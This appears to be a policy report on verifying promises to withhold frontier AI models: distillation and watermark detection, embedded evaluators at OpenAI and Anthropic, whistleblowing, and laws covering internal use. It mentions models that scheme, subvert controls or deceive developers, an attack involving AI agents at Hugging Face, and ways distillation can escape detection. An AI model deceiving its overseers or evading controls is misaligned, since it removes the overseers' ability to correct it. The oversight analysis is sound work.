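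Further fine-tuning on unmarked text made the watermark harder to detect. Even with the one-token watermark and a looser 1% false-positive rate, the detection rate fell to 16% after training on multilingual mathematics and to 1% after training on general reasoning. Traces remained in the weights, but finding them required access to the weights and the original training text.

The share of watermarked training data may matter more for a non-release commitment. With the three-token watermark, the method did no better than chance when 10% or less of the student model's fine-tuning examples were watermarked. It also detected almost nothing when student models fine-tuned on mathematics were tested on conversation. A developer that mixed a modest amount of the withheld model's text into a large training set would probably go undetected.

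*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect distillation without a watermark. The method compares the probability that the suspect model assigns to a candidate teacher's answers with the probability that an earlier model from the same line assigns to them. A large increase suggests that the suspect learned from that teacher. For seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the method picked R1 out of ten candidates every time.

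Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher is harder.

| What Rawat and colleagues tested | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, after calibration on other R1 students | 92.9% |
| Laboratory students, after calibration on other students of the same teachers | 82.9% |
| Laboratory students of a teacher absent from the calibration | 60.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. When the teacher was unfamiliar and not among the candidates, the method also identified the wrong model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. A withheld model would normally be unfamiliar, so the lowest figure is probably the most relevant.

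The method also needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to given text, which many hosted services don't reveal. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, they never identified it as the teacher. *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) reports detecting every distilled model at a 2% significance level, but this preliminary study used one small teacher and also relied on its reasoning. If a product's weights are public, *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a method that needs neither the teacher's weights nor the training data.

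### The 722 manuscripts

According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the unreleased model that it claimed in September had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, selected from the model's work on about 4,000 problems. OpenAI also published many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. It gave abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports.

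OpenAI says it is working to release the model but has given no date, and it has made no publicly known promise to withhold it. The manuscripts are still a good test of how a developer might word such a promise.

| Wording of the promise | Would publishing the manuscripts break it? |
|---|---|
| No outsider will receive the weights | No |
| No outsider will be able to query the model | No, if staff chose the problems; arguably yes, if outsiders could submit problems and get proofs back |
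| No outsider will receive the model's outputs | Yes, with the first manuscript |
| The developer will release no model trained on the outputs | Not immediately, but a later product could break it |
| The developer will not let others train on the outputs | Yes, if the licence allows training |

A developer could break the fourth promise by accident. OpenAI published the manuscripts under an open-source licence, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If OpenAI later trained a product on public text, that text could include its own model's proofs. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a test for whether particular examples were used to train a distilled model. But a positive result would prove little, since any rival could have trained on the same public pages.

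Training on the manuscripts would probably transfer much less ability than a distillation campaign would. If they average 20,000 tokens each, which is a guess, they total about 14 million tokens. That is less than 0.4% of the 4 billion or so that can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and the manuscripts leave out most of the reasoning. A developer that uses a withheld model to generate training data isn't limited to this amount and can include all the reasoning.

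A customer who runs a program written by a withheld model can't ask the model for another one, but a ban on releasing any of the model's outputs would still forbid selling the program. At a company whose models write most of its code, such a ban would block almost every product. A more workable promise would allow the developer to publish reviewed proofs and programs but forbid it to train any released model on the withheld model's outputs. The training ban would be the hardest part for outsiders to check.

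A company can also publish a model's results before releasing the model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited its results to an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI called its next major model and later sold to customers. A promise to withhold a model that allows its results to be published should therefore specify whether the model may be released later.

The manuscripts are outsiders' only sample of the withheld model's answers, and a poor one, because OpenAI selected the results, people edited at least one of them, and the company published neither the prompts nor the model's name. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had urged AI companies to disclose the model and prompts, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. If OpenAI also gave a verifier a hash of the weights, a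 trusted computer could repeat some of the work and check which model produced it.

### What the developer has to supply

| Test | What the verifier needs | Does the developer have to help? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a product with its own earlier answers | An account and saved answers | No |
| Compare a product with the withheld model | Answers from the withheld model to the same prompts | Yes, unless a partner or a leak supplies them |
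| Look for requests passed to another model | The public model's weights | Yes for a closed product, no for an open one |
| Look for a planted fingerprint | The secret queries, and proof that no unmarked copy exists | Yes |
| Look for an inherited watermark | The key, and the teacher's answers under real and decoy keys | Yes |
| Look for distillation without a watermark | The teacher's answers with their reasoning, and usually an earlier version of the product and its probabilities | Usually |

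An outsider acting alone can therefore notice that a product has changed, but can't normally connect it to a model nobody outside has seen. The developer could make a basic test possible without revealing much. A trusted computer could confirm the hash of the withheld weights, then run the model ten times on each of 25 prompts chosen by the verifier. At 50 tokens an answer, this would produce 12,500 tokens, and the verifier could spend a few dollars to compare them with the output of any product on sale. This would catch a developer that had only relabelled the withheld model. For a further-trained or distilled version, the verifier would do better to ask for the product's training records.

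## Outside evaluators and employees as witnesses

A verifier who asks a developer for training records will also want to talk to the people who made them. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in a new version of its Bing search engine in India, before OpenAI had released the model and without approval from OpenAI's safety board. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote in a letter to Sam Altman that Microsoft first denied the test and changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

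### What people know that records don't show

A log can show that an engineer copied a model's weights to a partner's server, but not why. The engineer might have been repairing a fault, setting up a trial for one customer or preparing a launch. The people involved know the purpose, and an evaluator can question several of them separately and compare their answers.

Staff also know where the company's practice differs from its written rules. The rules may require the weights to stay in a data center while a team in a hurry keeps a checkpoint somewhere more convenient. If five people share a password, the access log shows only one name. This can happen without bad intentions, and an evaluator who only read the rules would miss it.

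People with inside access can also reveal models that the public has never heard of. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reviewed data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's account listed three recent internal models, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October.

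Including the internal models also changed the finding. With them, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could claim that progress had jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace.

Employees are less reliable about quantities. Those who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, which is hard to reconcile with a pace of progress that had only roughly doubled. In a review from May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for drawing conclusions about risk from a staff survey, because of its sample size and framing and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. An evaluator checking a non-release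 commitment should therefore ask employees about facts, such as whether anyone outside the company has used the model, rather than how well the company protects it.

### What an evaluator would need for each claim

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its staff and systems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that such evaluators should try to verify or falsify the developer's specific claims. Apollo was thinking of claims about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. The design suits non-release just as well, because the six claims in a full commitment are already testable.

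| Claim | Records the evaluator would read | Whom to ask, and about what |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy of the weights is accounted for | The weight inventory, export logs and storage bills | Training engineers: where checkpoints go when something breaks |
| No outsider can query the model | Access logs, account lists and partner contracts | Sales staff: who has had a demonstration |
| No released model derives from it | Release plans, and the starting weights and data of coming products | Product teams: whose outputs they trained on |
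| Internal use stays within agreed limits | Request logs, agents' permissions and internal chat | Ordinary users: what they do with the model on a busy day |
| No undeclared compute runs it | Chip purchases, cloud bills and job schedules | Finance staff: which bills match no entry in the chip inventory |
| Copies said to be deleted are gone | Backup catalogues and disposal records | Technicians: what happened to each disk |

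The evaluator has to be able to choose which records to see and which people to interview. If the company chooses, a dishonest company can leave out a technician who made an extra copy of the model, and even an honest one may not think to include him.

Evaluators need the right to publish as much as they need access. If an evaluator finds an unregistered copy but is not allowed to say so, the public learns nothing from the finding. The essential findings are short and reveal few trade secrets: whether the evaluator found a breach, which of the six claims it checked, and what the developer refused to show.

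### The September pledges and Anthropic's first choice

On 12 September 2026, in a call to slow frontier AI development, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

Until then, outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss both dangers that arise during internal use and weaknesses in a company's procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every deployment. A model that the developer never plans to release may not get such a test.

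In mid-September Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's staff are to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for the work directly. According to CNBC, it said publicly that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, and that the field had no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

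Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, in which it promotes Anthropic's AI tools to large companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that the two firms' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. Faculty's evaluators may still be scrupulous, but an unfavourable report could cost their parent company more than the evaluation contract, and readers of a favourable report would have to take that into account.

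Work on METR's 11-week study began well before the pledge and was separate from it, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

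| Assessor | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether safeguards would detect it | Access covers only agreed claims, models and periods |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase covers only that run |
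| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's arrangement with OpenAI has the most detailed public terms. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert controls, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI is to provide relevant code and data, results from training runs, and access to query intermediate versions of models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not because it is unflattering.

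Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Stricter rules apply to conversations with staff. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

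These rules would cause serious problems in a non-release check. Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that a partner has been using the withheld model. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could not repeat what the engineer had said and would need a log or contract showing the same thing. Apollo could still tell readers that OpenAI had refused a confirmation, which would be a useful warning.

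Transluce's pilot is shorter. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff were to start in early December and stay six weeks. They were to have access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and to the models' unedited written reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report.

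Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

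In October METR outlined a wider assessment, designed to find the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that evaluators should "ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to" that of an employee who studies similar questions, including access to the training code. METR also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than this proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

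None of these arrangements was designed to verify non-release, and neither was METR's proposal. They all cover how models behave and whether the developer would notice bad behaviour. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. An Apollo researcher studying internal deployment might happen to see that a partner has a login, but nobody is assigned to count copies of the weights or compare the release plans with a promise. The closest to such a check is a follow-up that Transluce and OpenAI intend for early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

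### What six days of access produced

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating July's attack on Hugging Face, but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data, according to Reuters.

They had far more material than three people could read, so they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' outputs were often missing key details, wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

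The visit was still worthwhile because it produced an account of the agents' conduct that did not come from OpenAI alone. The researchers stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they were examining a known attack within a known period, whereas someone checking for a secret release would not know whether there was anything to find or where to look. Missing transcripts are noticeable when investigators know an attack took place, but an inspector might not notice that a log of a partner's access was missing. An AI agent could also summarise thousands of log entries well and still miss the whole violation by overlooking one.

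### Who decides what evaluators may publish

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from working inside two developers at once.

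Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. If Faculty counts as new, its first reports would need Anthropic's approval. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

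OpenAI's reply is a change from its earlier terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company reviews and approves publications by outside assessors. Under the contract excerpts it printed, non-public models and everything they write are confidential. This rule works tolerably for a delayed model, because the restriction ends when the model is released. If OpenAI never released a model, an evaluator might still need the company's permission to publish years later.

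Transluce's restriction on internal-only models has a similar effect. A withheld model is internal-only by definition, so an evaluator working under this restriction could tell the board committee about a breach but might not be able to tell anyone else. This would be one of the easiest terms to change, because the evaluator could keep the model's abilities secret and still say whether anyone outside the company had used it.

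METR's work at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can disagree in public even under heavy redaction. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although Anthropic had denied this.

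McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Similar redactions might be acceptable when an evaluator checks that a model has not been released, because readers mostly need the verdict rather than the storage maps and security logs behind it. Without that evidence, however, they have to rely on the evaluator's independence.

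Pressure on evaluators can also be indirect. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after comments from OpenAI, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also admitted that some drafting decisions were influenced by a worry that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident.

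### Money, friends and time

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce takes none for its pilot. But METR accepts free access to models, and it disclosed that this access and its work with non-public models give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It shares a research center with some of those companies' staff, and some METR staff have close personal relationships with company employees. The field is so small that a rule against any such tie would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

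Goodfire's position is more awkward. According to The Information, in a report relayed by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but thezvi thinks Goodfire's agreement looks much like contract work, and a firm whose findings go mainly to its host's researchers is closer to a consultant than to an auditor.

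Donations can let evaluators work without a developer's money. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and donations don't oblige developers to give evaluators access. SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that 20 business days are often necessary.

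### Continuous presence and surprise

The current pilots lack some practices used in nuclear inspection. Inspectors at American nuclear plants, for example, work on site all the time, so they learn what an ordinary week looks like and have a better chance of noticing when something changes. Apollo's four months might be long enough for that, but Transluce's six weeks are probably too short.

Inspectors can also arrive with little warning. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that many states have with the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspectors who are already at a site can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice. If an AI developer knew about each visit well in advance, it could stop cheating before the inspectors arrived.

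Surprise visits still have to be frequent. Suppose a developer secretly lets a partner use a withheld model on 10 of the 250 working days in a year, and inspectors come on six random days. There is about a 22% chance that at least one visit falls on a day of secret use, and the inspectors would then have to notice it. Evaluators present every working day would be there for all 10. Inspectors could also examine logs from the days before they arrived, so even a rare visit is more useful than this calculation suggests, provided the logs are complete.

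Evaluators can hide their questions as well as their timing. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google DeepMind staff wrote that in a pilot with AVERI, an institute that develops AI auditing, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA compares a state's declarations with the agency's own inspections and with outside sources, such as news reports and scientific papers. States must list all the nuclear material at a facility, with its form and location, and the agency keeps the list confidential. An inventory of model weights could work the same way, with only the evaluator seeing the details. Krawec thinks compulsory hardware lists are a long way off, because no body has the authority to demand them. A public database of announcements, leaks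 and research papers would be feasible now, since nobody needs a developer's consent to build one. It might have helped detect GPT-4 in India, if users had posted about unusually good answers from Bing.

### Employees who report a breach

An employee who sees a breach may be the only witness, and has a lot to lose by reporting it. As passed in 2025, California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish staff who work on the most serious safety risks for reporting certain breaches of the law or catastrophic dangers to a manager with the right authority, the state attorney general or a federal authority. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists. A company that quietly lets a partner use a model it had promised to withhold may break its promise without creating a catastrophic danger or breaking any law, so SB 53 may not protect an employee who reports it.

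Company policy can fill part of the gap. Since April 2024, OpenAI has run a 24-hour line on which employees can report concerns anonymously. The company prohibits retaliation and recognises a right to go to government agencies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* defines misconduct to include intentional violations of company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. Breaking a promise to withhold a model would therefore qualify most clearly if OpenAI had written the promise into such a policy, and a promise made only in a press statement might not be enough.

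These reports go to OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams. That is fine if a rogue engineer is responsible for the breach, but much less useful if senior management approved it. In an undated review, AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public commitment by a frontier company. Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its own safety framework, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies.

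In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that the reason was "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this characterisation and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to working with them.

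All three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, according to thezvi. Balesni later wrote that, in the week he left, he had watched outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He wrote that he had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and that nobody had a good answer.

Both accounts could be true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed, and OpenAI may have had a reason it can't discuss. Whoever is right, other employees who are unsure whether they may talk to an evaluator will probably say less.

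If 50 people know of a breach and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is about 64%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance of a report falls to about 22%. If only five people know, it is less than 10% even when each has a 2% chance of reporting. These percentages are illustrative, and people in one office are not really independent, since the same dismissal can frighten all of them. Employees are therefore most likely to expose a large project, such as a secret training run or a product built on a withheld model, and much less likely to expose two colleagues who copy the weights to a disk.

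A non-release commitment could make reporting safer by naming an outside body to which any employee or contractor may report a breach, anonymously and without asking permission. The developer would have to promise in writing that such a report doesn't violate its confidentiality rules. Under Apollo's present terms, by contrast, OpenAI could learn that an unlisted employee had approached the assessors before the employee said anything of substance. The outside body wouldn't need to publish the tip or prove it from the employee's word alone. It could request logs from several servers, including the one the employee named, so that the request didn't reveal the source.

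## Laws that reach unreleased models

Evaluators of a withheld model can report only what their agreements with its developer allow, but a law can require the developer to disclose more. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 phases in its duties over 2027 and 2028. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. All five cover internal use to some extent, but none directly forbids a developer from releasing a model it has promised to withhold.

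| Law | Does it cover internal use? | What the developer must report | Who can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Probably in many cases, but the boundary is untested | A general safety framework and serious incidents; a detailed report on a model only when it goes on the market | The European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Quarterly summaries of risk assessments; serious incidents within 15 days | No routine inspection |
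| New York RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers, if the model has a link to the state | The same summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours; a registration every two years | No routine inspection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large developers | The same summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours; a registration every year | An independent auditor, once a year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, and the government could suspend it | Catastrophic risks, including those from internal use; serious incidents; a registration | An independent auditor once a year, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers |

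### How the state laws treat internal use

The three state laws share much of their wording. They cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of their duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. A limited release such as that of Mythos Preview would count as deployment. The definition excludes internal use and access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The second exclusion presumably covers access by embedded evaluators and many contractors.

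Other clauses cover internal use. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights, how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, and how it reviews the risks before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

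A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If a withheld model only doubled its owner's research speed or helped a few executives gain influence, the summary wouldn't have to mention it. The summary also doesn't have to list the developer's models, their users or the copies of their weights.

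The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Under the state laws, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. A spy agency could steal a withheld model and use it quietly for years without triggering the theft clause. The injury requirement also means that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face probably wouldn't qualify as loss of control. It might qualify under another clause, about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it had. The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury requirement for both theft and loss of control, which would help anyone trying to keep track of copies.

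New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), adds a registration requirement and lets a new state office write further reporting rules. The office could use this power to ask for a list of internal models, but it is not required to.

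Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring annual independent audits (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). Registration and whistleblower protection begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

Because of the revenue threshold, a laboratory such as SSI that has not yet sold a product could train a very powerful model with investors' money without counting as a "large" developer. It would then have no duty to publish a framework or send summaries of internal risks. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is lower, at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, but a laboratory with no sales might still fall below it unless the interest on its investors' money counts as revenue.

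### The European rules

Kwon and Casper argue that the EU's AI Act covers much internal use of AI models, even though most of its duties for general-purpose models depend on a model being placed "on the market". The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. One of its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. A developer that connects a model to its own code and tools for daily work has arguably done that. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exemption shouldn't cover a model used to speed up the development of commercial products.

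The same recital, number 97, also has an exception that weakens their argument. Under it, a developer's duties for a model shouldn't apply if the developer uses the model only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Anthropic could hardly rely on that exception for a model that writes much of the code behind its products. A company that used a withheld model only to prove theorems might have a better case for the exception.

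The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can sign and follow to show they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they must give the Commission a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when they place it on the market. For an unreleased model, the main document is a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. The Commission could therefore learn about a serious incident without having seen any test results for the model that caused it.

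Once the Commission knows what to ask for, it can demand documents and access to a model for its own evaluation, and fine a developer that refuses. Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's original timetable allowed such fines from August 2026.

### Unclear scope

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in how these laws deal with internal use. One is that companies and regulators can't always tell which internal uses a law covers. For instance, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff who use a model, the hours it runs or how much the company depends on it.

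*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts and found that most could be read as covering internal deployment when they used the word "deploy". Later American drafting has made that reading harder. The state laws restrict the word to access by third parties and deal with internal use separately. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defined deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deployment by developers that didn't cooperate with the government's evaluations would not have applied to a model that never left the company.

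The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would narrow this gap by requiring large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally at all. Its text omits the word "extensively", which Illinois kept.

A withheld model may also fall outside a state's law because of where it is developed and used. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws have created a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else. This reasoning applies to public products but not to a withheld model, which might run in a Texas data center for staff in California and never operate in New York or Illinois.

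SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and all three state laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore withhold a model from the public, supply it to the military, and have fewer duties under state law for the military's use of the model than for its own.

A derivative can also fall outside these laws because of its size. Training takes approximately 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights used per token and *D* is the number of training tokens. A student model that uses 30 billion weights per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1/37 of the threshold. If its teacher was a withheld frontier model, the student might have some of the teacher's dangerous skills. The state laws count later training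 of an existing model towards the threshold, but they don't clearly count the computation used to train a separate teacher.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing legal duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Regulators would often have to take the company's word for that. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but it might cover harmless models and miss a dangerous one that ran only briefly.

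### Assessments fixed in time

Another gap is that staff can keep changing an internal model after they assess it. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be able to do much more, although each change looked too small to report. The quarterly summaries in the state laws limit how long this can go on, but the developer decides which changes count as substantial. Under the EU's Code, developers should reassess a model when its abilities change materially, but they also make the first judgement about whether that has happened.

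Illinois's annual audits don't solve this problem, because an auditor could visit shortly before the most important change of the year. The FRONTIER Act might help more. It would require developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier would assess the developer continuously and could see unredacted records at any time.

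The bill would also have a new official in the Department of Commerce set criteria for which changes to a model are substantial, so the company wouldn't decide alone. But it defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is *deployed*, such as publishing its weights. Daily training of a model that stays inside the company might therefore not qualify, however much it changes the model.

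### Regulators who cannot learn what exists

The last gap is the most serious for verifying non-release. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company's activity before demanding information about it. With an internal model, the regulator may need the information to establish that the law applies. The 2025 federal bill would have let officials request code, training data and weights, but they would have needed to know which company to ask.

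New York has narrowed this gap a little. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its identity, addresses, main owners and contacts. Kwon and Casper point out that officials can learn from this which companies to watch, but not which models those companies have.

Illinois has narrowed it further by requiring audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a shift from companies' own reports to independent verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The audit covers the developer's duty to send summaries of internal risks, so the auditor has reason to ask which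 internal models the developer assessed. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days.

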